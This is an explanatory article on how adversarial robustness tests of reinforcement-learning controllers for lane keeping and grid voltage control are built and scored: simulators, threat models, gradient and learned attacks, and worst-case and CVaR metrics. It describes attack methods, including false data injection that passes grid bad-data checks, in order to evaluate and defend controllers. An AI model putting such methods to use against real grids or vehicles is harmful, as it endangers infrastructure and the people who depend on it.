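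This separation prevents low losses from hiding a breach, but it makes the reward nearly useless as a measure of voltage safety. In the two-bus example, the sensor error would improve the reward, because it leaves the inverter idle and so reduces line loss. PowerZooJax would also record no violation, because the full equation puts the bus at 1.056 p.u., which is inside its voltage band but outside PowerGym's narrower one.

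PowerZooJax's main technical advance is speed. Pan and colleagues rewrote the solver as matrix calculations that run on a graphics processor alongside the training. With 4,096 copies of the 141-bus task running at once, it simulates about 415,000 steps a second, roughly 2,000 times as many as the version with a conventional solver. A search for the most damaging attack needs many simulated runs, so a fast solver lets researchers search more thoroughly.

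### Grid2Op mainly tests the control of power lines

Grid2Op, an open-source platform from the French transmission operator RTE, is the best-known simulator for reinforcement learning on power grids, but it was not designed for voltage control. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a version with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators, in which the agent (Grid2Op's word for the controller) acts every five minutes. The agent can reroute power by reconnecting lines and equipment within substations (changing the topology), change how much active power generators produce (redispatch), limit wind and solar output, and use storage.

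In Grid2Op, an agent normally cannot set the generators' voltages. The documentation page *Voltage Controler* assigns the safety of the power lines to the agent and the voltages to a separate component. The basic version of that component reads the voltage settings from a data file and ignores any that the agent proposes. The *Action* page includes generator voltage among the things an action can change, but those actions may come from the simulator as well as from the agent. That page's table of main action properties omits voltage, and the page *Elements modeled in this environment and their main properties* labels the voltage setting "internal".

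Since version 1.12.2, Grid2Op has included an optional component that lets the agent override the voltages in the file. A study of voltage control on Grid2Op should say that it uses this option.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, follows the platform's usual purpose, with 32 tasks that use topology actions and 7 in which the agent adjusts generation. The reward favours keeping the grid running and penalises overloaded or disconnected lines and redispatching costs. A high score under attack on such a task is evidence of how well a controller handles line overloads, but little evidence of whether it can hold voltages within limits.

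| Simulator | Network | Devices | Time step | Reward | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerGym | 13, 34, 123 or about 8,500 buses | Capacitors, tap changers, batteries | 1 hour | Penalties for breaches, device use and losses | Total size of breaches beyond 5% |
| Volt-VAR dataset (Gao and Yu) | 13, 123 or 8,500 buses | Capacitors, tap changers | 30 minutes | Four versions, with penalties for deviations or breaches | Number of breaches beyond 5%, in two of the four rewards |
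| MAPDN | 33, 141 or 322 buses | Solar inverters | 3 minutes | Penalties for voltage deviation and reactive power | Share of steps with all buses in range; share of voltages out of range |
| PowerZooJax, 33-bus task | 33 buses | Flexible loads | 30 minutes | Line losses only | Number of buses outside 0.94–1.06 p.u. |
| PowerZooJax, 141-bus task | 141 buses | Batteries, solar inverters, flexible loads | 30 minutes | Line losses only | Same count, plus overloaded lines and device limits |
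| Grid2Op, as in *RL2Grid* | Transmission grids of various sizes | Substation connections, generators | Usually 5 minutes | Survival, line overloads, redispatch cost | Overloaded and disconnected lines |

### What a series of steady states leaves out

A power-flow solver computes the network's steady state, after every device has finished responding. A simulated day is a series of such states. Gao and Yu solve each half hour as an independent problem because they consider 30 minutes a long interval. That is reasonable for tap changers and capacitors, which operate only a few times a day, but it leaves out everything that happens between steady states.

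The simulation omits fast transients. Switching a capacitor can make the voltage jump for a fraction of a second before it settles, and a passing cloud can cut solar output and restore it within a few minutes. Shorter time steps capture such events only if the data contain them. MAPDN advances in three-minute steps, but Wang and colleagues interpolated most of its demand values from readings taken 15 minutes apart, then added random noise, which does not reproduce a real surge in demand.

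Simulators for local networks also leave out protection. Real inverters disconnect when the voltage stays too far from nominal, and circuit breakers cut off overloaded lines. In these simulators, an inverter at 1.2 p.u. normally keeps running, and the only effect is a larger recorded violation. PowerGym never ends an episode early, however bad the voltages become.

MAPDN stops the simulation if the inverters push the network beyond its loading capacity, and sets the reward for that step to −200. A step in which every bus sits exactly on its voltage limit reduces the reward by 0.05 under the absolute penalty, not counting the penalty for reactive power. One overload therefore reduces the total reward as much as 4,000 such steps, or more than eight days of simulated time. An average reward over several episodes may mostly reflect whether a single overload occurred.

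Extreme demand can also leave the equations without a solution. In the two-bus network, this happens once the load exceeds about 3.8 times the panels' full output. A real network would suffer a voltage collapse, which develops over seconds or minutes and may cause a blackout. In the simulator, the solver fails to find an answer, and the designers have to decide how to score this failure.

The third omission is the behaviour of the inverters. Suppose the panels in the two-bus network run at half output, which would lift the voltage to 1.03 p.u. The inverter follows a steep droop curve, absorbing 0.3 units of reactive power for every 0.01 p.u. above nominal and supplying it at the same rate below nominal. The approximate equation has a steady solution at 1.014 p.u., but an inverter that jumps to a new setting after each measurement never reaches it. It alternately absorbs and supplies too much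 reactive power, so the voltage ends up swinging between 0.986 and 1.046 p.u. Real inverters adjust more gradually, which damps the swings. Engineers need a model of that adjustment to find out which slopes are safe.

The same omission complicates MAPDN's comparison between droop control and learned controllers. Wang and colleagues note that droop control relies on a fast loop inside the inverter, so in effect it acts many times during each three-minute step, while the learned controllers act only once. This difference in speed may explain some of droop control's advantage.

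Pan and colleagues mention ANDES-Gym, a simulator that models these dynamics, and Grid2Op can in principle work with a dynamic solver. Dynamic solvers need far more computation because they simulate the network in many small time steps for every decision the controller makes.

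## What can the simulated attacker do?

A controller's score under attack means little without the threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, its knowledge, and what it may change and by how much. Tests of lane keeping and voltage control differ on all of these points.

### Where the attack enters

An attacker can interfere with the control cycle at three places:

- An observation attack falsifies the measurements and leaves the physical state as it is. The sensor error in the two-bus example had the same effect.
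- An action attack alters the command between the controller and the machine, for instance by adding a few degrees to every steering angle.
- A dynamics attack changes the physical system itself, as a gust of wind or a sudden extra load would.

*Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a general benchmark with more than sixty tasks, uses much the same division. Its users also choose whether the disturbance is random or adversarial, and whether it acts at every step or only occasionally.

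Where an attack enters the control loop affects which defences can work. Suppose a simple controller steers back by 0.2 radians for every metre of offset. If an action attack adds 0.1 radians to every command, the car drifts sideways until the controller's correction cancels the attack, half a metre from the centre. The integral term of a PID controller would build up over time and bring the car back. An observation attack that shifts the measured offset by half a metre also leaves the car half a metre off centre, but the integral term can't correct this because the measured error is zero. Only a second source of information, such as another sensor, can reveal the problem.

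Papers use the labels for attack types loosely. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* calls its lane-keeping attack a dynamics attack, although the attacker adds an offset to the steering command. In the preprint's voltage task, the attacker falsifies sensor readings, so the two tasks test different weaknesses.

A dynamics attack on a grid could come through household devices. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) cites a simulation based on the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could set off cascading failures by choosing the right moment.

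### Acting on a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave observation attacks their usual mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an attacker, ν, to the ordinary decision process. At each step:

1. The system is in the true state s.
2. The attacker shows the controller a false state ν(s), with ‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε.
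3. The controller chooses an action a on the basis of ν(s).
4. The system moves on from s, and the simulator computes the reward from what really happened.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. For a fixed controller, the lowest expected reward that the attacker can force from state s satisfies

V(s) = min E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]

where the minimum is over all permitted false states, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the false state as the action. In a system with few states, a computer can solve it exactly. For a neural network with continuous measurements, researchers can only approximate the answer, so they need a method of searching for harmful false readings.

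### Four ways to search

The test that takes the least computation adds random noise of up to ε to each measurement. It is also the weakest, because random errors largely cancel out. If a controller gives equal weight to 100 measurements, errors of size ε that all push its output in the same direction change it about 17 times as much as typical random errors of up to ε.

An attacker who can read the network's parameters can calculate which way to push. The gradient, ∇J, gives the effect of a small change in each measurement on some measure of harm, J. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates it once and moves each measurement by the full budget in the harmful direction:

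ν(s) = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

If the network's output changed in a straight line, no attack within the budget could do better. Real networks are curved, so a direction that is harmful close to the true state may be harmless further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

sₖ₊₁ = Π( sₖ + α · sign(∇J(sₖ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any measurement that has gone past the budget back to its limit.

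*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* compares FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.1 p.u. FGSM pushed 92.1% of the falsified voltages to the limit and PGD only 43.9%, yet PGD caused more voltage violations, so the size of the falsification doesn't reliably indicate how strong an attack is. The strength of PGD also depends on the number and size of its steps. The study used 20 steps of 0.0125 p.u., enough to cross the permitted range from any starting point. With five such steps from the true reading, PGD could have used at most 0.0625 p.u., less than two-thirds of the budget, and the controller would have looked more robust than it was.

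Both methods pick the most harmful reading for the present step. A car may leave its lane only after a series of small errors, so an attacker that plans ahead can do more damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such an attacker by reinforcement learning. Its action is the change to the measurements, and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. Training it requires running the controller many times, but not access to the controller's gradients. In simulations of walking robots, a strong earlier attack made the robots stop, while the learned attacker made them move backwards.

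The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which can fail, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the controller is robust. A new attacker trained from scratch against the finished controller, as in *Robust Adversarial Training*, is a harder test than the attacker the controller trained against.

### What the attacker has to know

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, classify attackers by whether they know the controller's network and how the physical system responds to actions. A white-box attacker knows both, a grey-box attacker knows one and a black-box attacker knows neither. Even a black-box attacker can be powerful, since Jiang and colleagues assume it knows the safety rule and can alter every sensor reading.

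In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how little an attacker needs. Their attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe operation and a matching simulator to practise in. It used these to build three models: a score for how far a state departs from the safe recordings, a substitute controller, and a predictor of the next measurement. At every step, it used projected gradient descent (PGD) on these models to compute a false reading, which it sent to the real controller.

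This attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. Recordings of a different controller on the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target controller. Keeping the network's parameters secret is therefore a weak defence if an attacker can obtain recordings and build a simulator. But the attacker still has to read and rewrite the measurements in real time, which may be the hardest part.

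Broda-Milian and colleagues studied attacks on a controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. An attacker that trained a copy of the controller on past measurements and actions needed larger falsifications to get the same effect as an attacker that had the controller's real parameters.

### Lower reward, more violations or different actions

An attacker that tries to lower the reward may never cause an accident. Jiang and colleagues proved that such attacks cannot guarantee a safety violation. For example, if a car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly, the attacker can lower the reward by delaying the car.

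An attack can also raise the safety cost while barely changing the reward. On a road in the MetaDrive simulator, Fan, Jiang and colleagues raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The cost counted time steps above 10 km/h. They recorded crashes and departures from the road separately, so the cost does not measure lane keeping.

Other attacks try to change the controller's action as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues call their 2020 version the maximal action difference attack. It is easy to apply because it doesn't need an estimate of future reward, but a large change in action may have little effect. For example, swinging the steering left and right at every step changes the action a great deal but may leave the car near the centre of its lane. When Broda-Milian and colleagues changed the battery controller's action at nearly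 every step, without aiming for a particular action, power consumption rose relatively little. An attack that always aimed for the worst action more than tripled consumption, though the false readings were obvious.

Some attackers have mixed goals, and the balance between them can differ from task to task. In *Robust Adversarial Training*, the attacker earns the negative of the controller's reward plus half the safety cost. In the lane-keeping task, where the reward is based on the squared offset, a car just over the 1.5-metre limit earns the attacker 2.25 points through the reward and 0.5 through the cost. In the grid task, a bus just above the voltage limit of 1.06 p.u. earns it 0.0036 points through the reward and 0.5 through the cost. The same formula therefore produces an attacker that mostly lowers reward in lane keeping but mostly seeks violations in the grid.

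### Errors that persist

If only the size of the falsification is limited, an attacker can report a car as too far left at one step and too far right 0.05 seconds later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that real disturbances rarely behave like this. Wind, for example, will probably still be blowing the same way a moment later. They add a second limit on how much the falsification can change between steps, usually a fifth of the size limit ε. If ε is 0.05 p.u. of voltage, the error can then change by at most 0.01 p.u. per step, so it needs five steps to grow from zero to its limit and ten to swing from one extreme to the other.

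The second limit only removes options from the attacker, so it can't make the true worst case any worse. But Liang and colleagues found that attacks under this limit could do more damage in practice than unrestricted ones, because the attacker had fewer options to search. When that happens, the unrestricted search must have missed the strongest attack, so any score based on that search is too favourable to the controller.

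"Time-correlated" can mean several things. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the permitted change between steps grow during the attack, and once this limit exceeds twice the overall budget, it no longer restricts the attacker. In *Robust Adversarial Training*, the attacker has a memory of its earlier changes, but the bounds listed for the two tasks limit only the size of each change. The attacker can learn to push steadily in one direction, but the bounds don't require it to.

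### What a budget permits

An error of 0.05 p.u. is half the width of the band from 0.95 to 1.05. It can make a bus at 1.06 and a bus at 0.96 both read 1.01. The first bus needs a lower voltage, but lowering the second by more than 0.01 would put it below its limit. No controller, learned or hand-designed, can tell the two apart from that reading alone.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training* doubles the budget to 0.1 p.u., the full width of the voltage band. The attacker can then make buses at 1.06 and 0.94 p.u. both read exactly 1, although they need opposite corrections. Utility voltage measurements are typically accurate to about 1% or better, so either budget represents deliberate falsification or a broken sensor rather than ordinary noise.

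Violations under such budgets do not necessarily come from a flaw in the neural network. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a 2021 paper with a robot that moved on a small grid of squares and was controlled by a lookup table. The attacker kept the robot from ever reaching its goal by shifting its apparent position by one square. More information helps in these cases. The same paper found that controllers with a memory of past measurements could be more robust, and a voltage controller may also have power readings and device positions to use.

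The attacker in *Robust Adversarial Training* can shift the steering angle by up to 0.1 radians, a fifth of the largest steering angle. An uncorrected error of that size soon takes a car out of its lane, as the example at 10 m/s showed. Here, though, the controller receives the car's true position and has enough steering left to counter the shift.

The way a paper measures the budget can matter as much as the number. Some budgets limit the change to each sensor reading separately (the L∞ norm), while others limit the square root of the sum of all squared changes (the L2 norm). *Robust Adversarial Training* describes its voltage budget both ways, as 0.05 p.u. for each sensor and as an L2 limit of 0.05. Under the first description, the attacker can shift every voltage on the paper's 14-bus network by 0.05 p.u., almost four times the shift of about 0.013 p.u. that the second allows if all voltages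 shift equally.

Budgets from different studies are even harder to compare. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) reports tests of driving controllers at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, while Fan, Jiang and colleagues used 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 on MetaDrive, in the simulator's own units. The first set isn't necessarily ten times as severe, because the units may differ. A budget of 0.05 means 5 centimetres if the simulator measures offset in metres, but 25 centimetres if it measures offset as a fraction of a 5-metre lane.

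Even within one test, the same attack budget can do more harm at some moments than at others. A false offset of 10 centimetres is harmless when the car is in the middle of a wide lane, but may make it leave the lane when it is near the edge. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the state, so that the controller can still earn a set share of the reward that a full-strength attack would put out of reach.

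A limit on the size of each change also leaves out many realistic errors. Low sun or a dirty lens can alter a whole camera image by far more than a typical ε. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) says that changes in contrast and brightness are more realistic for self-driving cars, and warns that terms like "robustness" and "certified defense" can sound more convincing to non-experts than they should.

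### Would an operator's checks catch false readings?

Operators of high-voltage grids usually have more measurements than they need. State estimation finds the network state that best fits all of them, and a bad-data check flags measurements that fit poorly. In a simplified linear form, the measurements are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, H describes the network and e is measurement error. The check uses the residual, z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the estimated state.

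Coordinated false readings can pass the residual check. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that if an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, for any vector c, the estimated state shifts by c and the residual is unchanged. The attacker must know the network and control every meter whose reading the attack changes.

FGSM and PGD choose errors that mislead the neural network, and those errors need not fit the physics of the grid. In the two-bus example, the panels' full output raises the voltage by 0.06 p.u. along the line. If the attacker adds 0.05 to the reading at the panels and subtracts 0.05 at the substation, the apparent rise becomes 0.16. That would take about 2.7 times the panels' full output, so a power meter on the line would reveal the error. If the attacker instead adds 0.05 to both readings, the apparent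 rise is still 0.06, and the false readings look like the effect of a tap changer further up the network. The operator would have to compare them with the recorded tap position to detect the attack.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training* limits only the size of the false voltage readings, so its results don't show whether a bad-data check would have stopped the attacks. But many local networks may have no such check, because they have too few meters to reveal contradictions between readings.

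Broda-Milian and colleagues looked for statistical traces of the attack. With a carefully chosen budget, the attack did significant harm even though the overall distribution of the false measurements did not differ significantly from that of the originals. But the changes from one measurement to the next stood out clearly. This suggests that an operator could catch a rapidly changing falsification by checking those changes, and that a slow drift would be harder to spot.

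### Attacks on physical systems

Fan, Jiang and colleagues also attacked a small robot car on an indoor track. The car's software turned each camera image into 128 numbers and added the measured speed and turning rate, and the attack changed these numbers by up to 0.1. The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of five runs with random noise of the same limit. This is rare physical evidence that a learned steering controller can fail under an observation attack. The attacker would already need access to the car's software, since the researchers did not try to fool the camera.

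Researchers have misled production driving systems from outside the vehicle. In a 2019 test, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed a few small stickers on the road, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the oncoming lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a road patch that looks like dirt and misleads the lane detection of comma's openpilot. On recorded drives, the attack succeeded in more than 97% of cases and took less than a second on average. When the researchers fed the resulting errors into a real car, it hit test obstacles even with automatic emergency braking.

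These systems detected lanes with neural networks, but openpilot at the time calculated its steering by model predictive control, so the patch attack is weak evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike a simulated attacker, someone using a patch can't choose a new error for every camera frame, but they can change part of the image by far more than most robustness tests allow.

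Documented intrusions into power systems have been cruder than the simulated attacks. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In benchmark terms, this was an action attack with no size limit. In March 2019, an attack on firewalls repeatedly cut the American company sPower's contact with its wind and solar sites for a few minutes at a time, without interrupting generation. The operator lost its measurements instead of receiving false ones.

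CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, confirmed in January 2026 that attackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant on 29 December 2025. At the farms, they damaged control equipment and cut communication with the grid operator, but electricity production continued. A voltage controller that depended on those farms would have lost their measurements and could not have sent them commands. A test that only slightly falsifies the controller's readings does not cover this failure.

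## What does worst-case reward measure?

Robustness studies often report one number for a controller under attack, the worst-case reward. It is defined as the lowest expected reward under any attacker within the perturbation budget, but researchers estimate it by trying some attackers and reporting the lowest average reward they find. The estimate can be far from the true value, and neither shows whether the controller stayed within its safety limits.

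### The lowest average over all permitted attackers

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* defines the worst-case reward of a controller π as

J(π) = min E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where the minimum is over all permitted attackers and E is the average over episodes. Each attacker gets one score, the average reward that the controller earns against it, and the worst-case reward is the lowest of these scores.

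Suppose a test tries three attackers, and the controller's average reward against them is 80, 65 and 72. The researchers report 65 as the worst-case reward. An untried fourth attacker might have brought the average down to 20, so 65 is only an upper bound on the true worst case, apart from random error in the averages. Trying more attackers can only lower the reported figure or leave it unchanged, and a weak set of attackers makes the controller look better than it is. Only a mathematical proof could show that no permitted attacker would lower the average further.

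Worst-case reward can be computed exactly for small systems. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the strongest attacker never needs to randomise, so an attack can be written as a table with one false reading for each true state. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best attack can be found in polynomial time, which means that computing time grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. But the problem itself can still be too large, since a simulated robot with 17 measurements has 10¹⁷ states even if each measurement takes only ten values.

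### How much the choice of attackers matters

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked two controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running forwards. One had ordinary training. The other had extra training to act similarly on similar readings. The perturbation budget was the same throughout, and each figure is an average over 50 episodes:

| Attack | Ordinary controller | Controller with extra training |
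|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 3,632 |
| Gradient attack guided by the controller's own reward estimate | 5,761 | 3,589 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 |
| Largest change in action | 1,836 | 3,624 |
| Black-box "snooping" attack | 1,637 | 3,616 |
| Attack guided by a separately trained reward estimate | 489 | 3,283 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | −660 | 3,028 |

A study that used only the first two attacks would have reported a worst-case reward of 5,486 for the ordinary controller and ranked it well above the other controller. The full set of attacks reverses that ranking. The lowest reward found, −660, is still only an upper bound on the true worst case.

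The strength of a learned attack depends on its settings, such as the learning rate, as well as its type. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the best settings differ from one controller to the next. They trained controllers with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of the same learned attack, with different settings. The strongest 5% of versions overlapped little from one defence to another. A researcher who copies attack settings from an earlier paper may therefore be running a weak test without knowing it.

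Andam and colleagues responded by testing each controller against 2,328 learned attackers; earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. One of the defences, WocaR-RL, was designed to improve worst-case reward. On HalfCheetah, it scored highest of the six methods when not attacked (5,666) and lowest under the strongest attack (−89). The researchers were proposing a rival method and had rewritten the older ones, so the comparison needs replication. The comparison also took about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot, which few studies of lane keeping or voltage control could match.

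### The lowest reward in 100 episodes

"Worst case" can also mean the worst single episode in a test. Suppose a controller earns 100 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1%, when it leaves the road. Its expected reward is 99. The chance of recording at least one 0 is about 10% in a test of 10 episodes, 63% in 100 episodes, and almost 100% in 1,000. The same controller's lowest recorded reward will therefore probably be 100 in the 10-episode test and 0 in the 1,000-episode test.

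The theoretical worst-case reward doesn't depend on the number of episodes, but it averages over them. If the strongest attacker makes the car leave the road in one episode out of a hundred, the worst-case reward is still 99. A reader needs to know which minimum a paper reports, and how many attackers and episodes the paper used to compute it.

Some published figures are harder to classify. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and summarised the results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters before averaging. If the strongest attack caused a disaster in a fifth of the episodes, the score would exclude those episodes.

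### Measures that look at the bad outcomes

Other measures lie between the average and the single worst episode. Suppose that under one attack, 95 of 100 episodes earn a reward of 100, four earn 60 and one earns 0. The average reward is 97.4 and the minimum is 0.

The worst-percentile reward is the cutoff for the worst episodes. Here the 5th percentile is 60, because 5% of the episodes earn 60 or less. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward of those worst episodes. At a level of 5%, it averages the five worst episodes, which gives 48. If the worst episode had earned −500 instead of 0, the percentile would still be 60, while CVaR would fall to −52. CVaR therefore reflects how bad the failures are, but it needs many test episodes. At a level of 1%, CVaR over 100 episodes is just the lowest reward.

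Andam and colleagues also apply CVaR to attackers instead of episodes. They score each attacker, then average the scores of the most damaging few per cent. In one comparison of five controllers, both the mean and the median over all attackers favoured a controller that failed catastrophically against some of them. CVaR is more sensitive to those failures, but the ranking can depend on the share of attackers averaged. On a simulated walking robot, their own method ranked above an older one when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but below it when they included more.

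This version of CVaR also depends on how many weak attackers are in the test. If one of ten attackers brings the reward down to 0 and the other nine leave it at 100, CVaR at the 10% level is 0. Adding ten more harmless attackers raises CVaR to 50, because the worst 10% now includes two attackers, one of them harmless, but the minimum reward is still 0.

### Reward as the budget grows

Each of these scores applies to a single perturbation budget, ε. A reward-versus-budget curve shows the results of the same test at several values of ε. Mohan and colleagues used five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and scored each curve by dividing the area under it by the area it would have if the controller kept its unattacked reward at every budget. A score of 1 means that the attack had no effect on average.

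Reward curves with different shapes can have the same area. One controller might keep its full reward of 100 up to a budget of 0.025, then drop to 0 by the largest budget, 0.05. Another might decline steadily from 100 to 50 over the same range. Both score 0.75 if the area is calculated with straight lines between the tested budgets.

Dividing by the unattacked reward causes other problems. One of Mohan and colleagues' controllers for landing a simulated spacecraft scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, apparently doing better than when it was not attacked. They attribute this to a poorly trained controller that small disturbances happened to help, and warn against reading it as robustness. On highway-v0, another controller scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with or without any of six defences, although some of those defences distorted the measurements enough to cut a different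 controller's score by more than two-thirds. The unaffected controller may have made little use of its measurements, since false readings have no effect on a controller that always takes the same action, even if it drives badly.

In voltage control, the ratio can rise when the controller performs worse. The rewards in MAPDN and PowerZooJax are negative because they subtract penalties or line losses from zero. An attack that doubled the losses at every budget above zero would give a ratio of nearly 2, which means an improvement on Mohan and colleagues' scale.

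No measure has become standard. Gu and colleagues list CVaR, worst-case performance and average performance under changed conditions as possible measures, but mostly report performance in the original environment.

### When a higher reward means more danger

More seriously, reward and safety can move in opposite directions. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied controllers that maximise reward while keeping their average safety cost below a limit. Any controller that earns more reward than the best controller within the limit must break the limit. Liu and colleagues call such controllers "tempting policies".

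So if an attacker can push the best controller's reward above its normal level, the controller must be breaking the limit, even if the attacker was not trying to cause danger.

A second result explains why the best controller has so little margin. Suppose the average cost may not exceed 5, the best controller has a cost of 3, and a tempting policy has a cost of 103. A controller that followed the tempting policy in 2% of episodes and the first controller in the rest would have an average cost of exactly 5 and earn more, so the first controller cannot be the best. Whenever tempting policies exist and the controller may mix strategies in this way, the best controller's average cost equals the limit.

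Liu and colleagues built two observation attacks on this basis. The maximum-reward attacker chooses the false reading that leads to the action with the highest estimated future reward. The maximum-cost attacker does the same for estimated future safety cost. Both use gradients to search within the perturbation budget.

They tested the attacks on six simulated tasks, pairing each of three robots (a car, a flying drone and a four-legged "ant") with two goals. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forwards quickly between two boundaries and incurs a safety cost at each step where it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving fast around a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. They trained each controller with five random seeds, to an average cost limit of 5 per episode, and ran 50 episodes per seed under each attack.

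The results for the car in the Run task, called Car-Run, were:

| Attack on Car-Run | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.16 |
| Random noise | 553 | 16.7 |
| Largest change in action | 501 | 0.04 |
| Largest change in action, only in risky states | 559 | 3.7 |
| Minimum reward | 497 | 0 |
| Maximum cost | 625 | 184 |
| Maximum reward | 625 | 184 |

An episode lasted 200 steps, so a cost of 184 fits a car that was speeding almost the whole time. Its reward rose by 11% because it was going faster. Someone who monitored only the reward would have concluded that the car was doing unusually well.

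The usual worst-case test, an attack that minimises reward, would have missed the danger. It produced the lowest reward, 497, but no safety cost. The attack meant to change the car's actions as much as possible also left the cost near zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that receives less reward may stay further from risky states. In Car-Run, random noise was more dangerous than either attack.

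Car-Run is the clearest case. The maximum-reward attacker raised both reward and cost in four of the six tasks. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, reward fell sharply as cost rose, so the drop in reward would have been a warning sign. In Drone-Circle, the action-changing attack caused a higher cost (42) than the maximum-cost attacker (24) or the maximum-reward attacker (20), so the maximum-cost attacker had not found the true maximum. Because an attack can miss the true worst case, a reported worst-case cost is a lower bound on the true value, and a reported worst-case reward is an upper bound.

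The proof applies to the best possible controller, and trained controllers fall short of it. When Liu and colleagues trained the car under the maximum-cost attack, its reward rose from 506 without an attack to 553 under that attack, where its cost was practically zero. A rise in a trained controller's reward therefore does not prove a violation. Training the drone this way in the Circle task cut its unattacked reward by more than half, and its cost under the maximum-reward attack still averaged 11, above the limit of 5.

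The main effect doesn't depend on one training algorithm. Liu and colleagues tried three others on Car-Run, and both new attacks raised the reward each time, with average costs between 14 and 168. In voltage control, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* also reports that the attack that lowered the reward more did not cause more violations.

A robustness test therefore needs both the reward and the cost for every attack. On Car-Run, the worst-case reward of 497 and the worst-case cost of 184 come from different attacks. The first did not harm safety, and the second raised the reward. If a paper reported only those two figures, readers might imagine one disastrous attack.

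### Does the argument apply to lanes and grids?

Liu and colleagues used simulated robots, and none of the tasks was lane keeping or voltage control. Car-Run has boundaries like a lane's, but it rewards speed. The argument about tempting policies applies only where a controller can get more reward by exceeding the safety limit.

A pure lane-centring reward, 1 / (1 + 4y²), is highest in the middle of the lane, where the car is also furthest from the lines. An attacker that maximised this reward would therefore help to centre the car. A maximum-cost attacker could still push the car out of the lane, but the reward would fall while it was outside.

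A reward for speed or distance changes this. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car 1.75 metres inside the lane centre travels almost 2% less far, so a reward for progress favours cutting the corner. The driving reward in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* is the car's speed as a fraction of a reference maximum, minus 1 for a collision. Going from half speed to full speed gains 0.5 per step, which offsets the collision penalty in two steps unless the collision ends the episode. The controller in that study sets only the acceleration, so the example is about crashes, not lane departures. The study's attacker, however, earns reward only for safety failures.

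In voltage control, a reward that counts only line losses can favor unsafe behavior. In the two-bus example, an attacker maximizing this reward would falsify the voltage reading to keep the inverter idle, which lowers losses. Whether this also causes a violation depends on the benchmark's voltage limit, because the voltage with an idle inverter exceeds 1.05 p.u. but not PowerZooJax's limit of 1.06 p.u.

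## What does a count of safety violations measure?

An attack can raise a controller's reward while making it more dangerous, so many robustness studies also report safety violations. "Violations" can mean several quantities, and a controller that does well on one may do badly on another.

### Steps, buses and episodes

Suppose ten buses exceed 1.05 p.u. during the same three-minute step. One paper may record this as a single violation and another as ten. Five quantities are easy to confuse:

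- Steps in breach: the number or share of time steps in which at least one measurement is outside its limit.
- Bus-steps in breach: the number of buses outside the limits, added up over all time steps.
- Episodes with any breach: the number or share of runs that contain at least one violation.
- Episodes over a tolerated total: the runs whose safety cost adds up to more than an allowance, such as ten steps outside the lane.
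- Size or duration: how far the car or the voltage went past the limit, and for how long.

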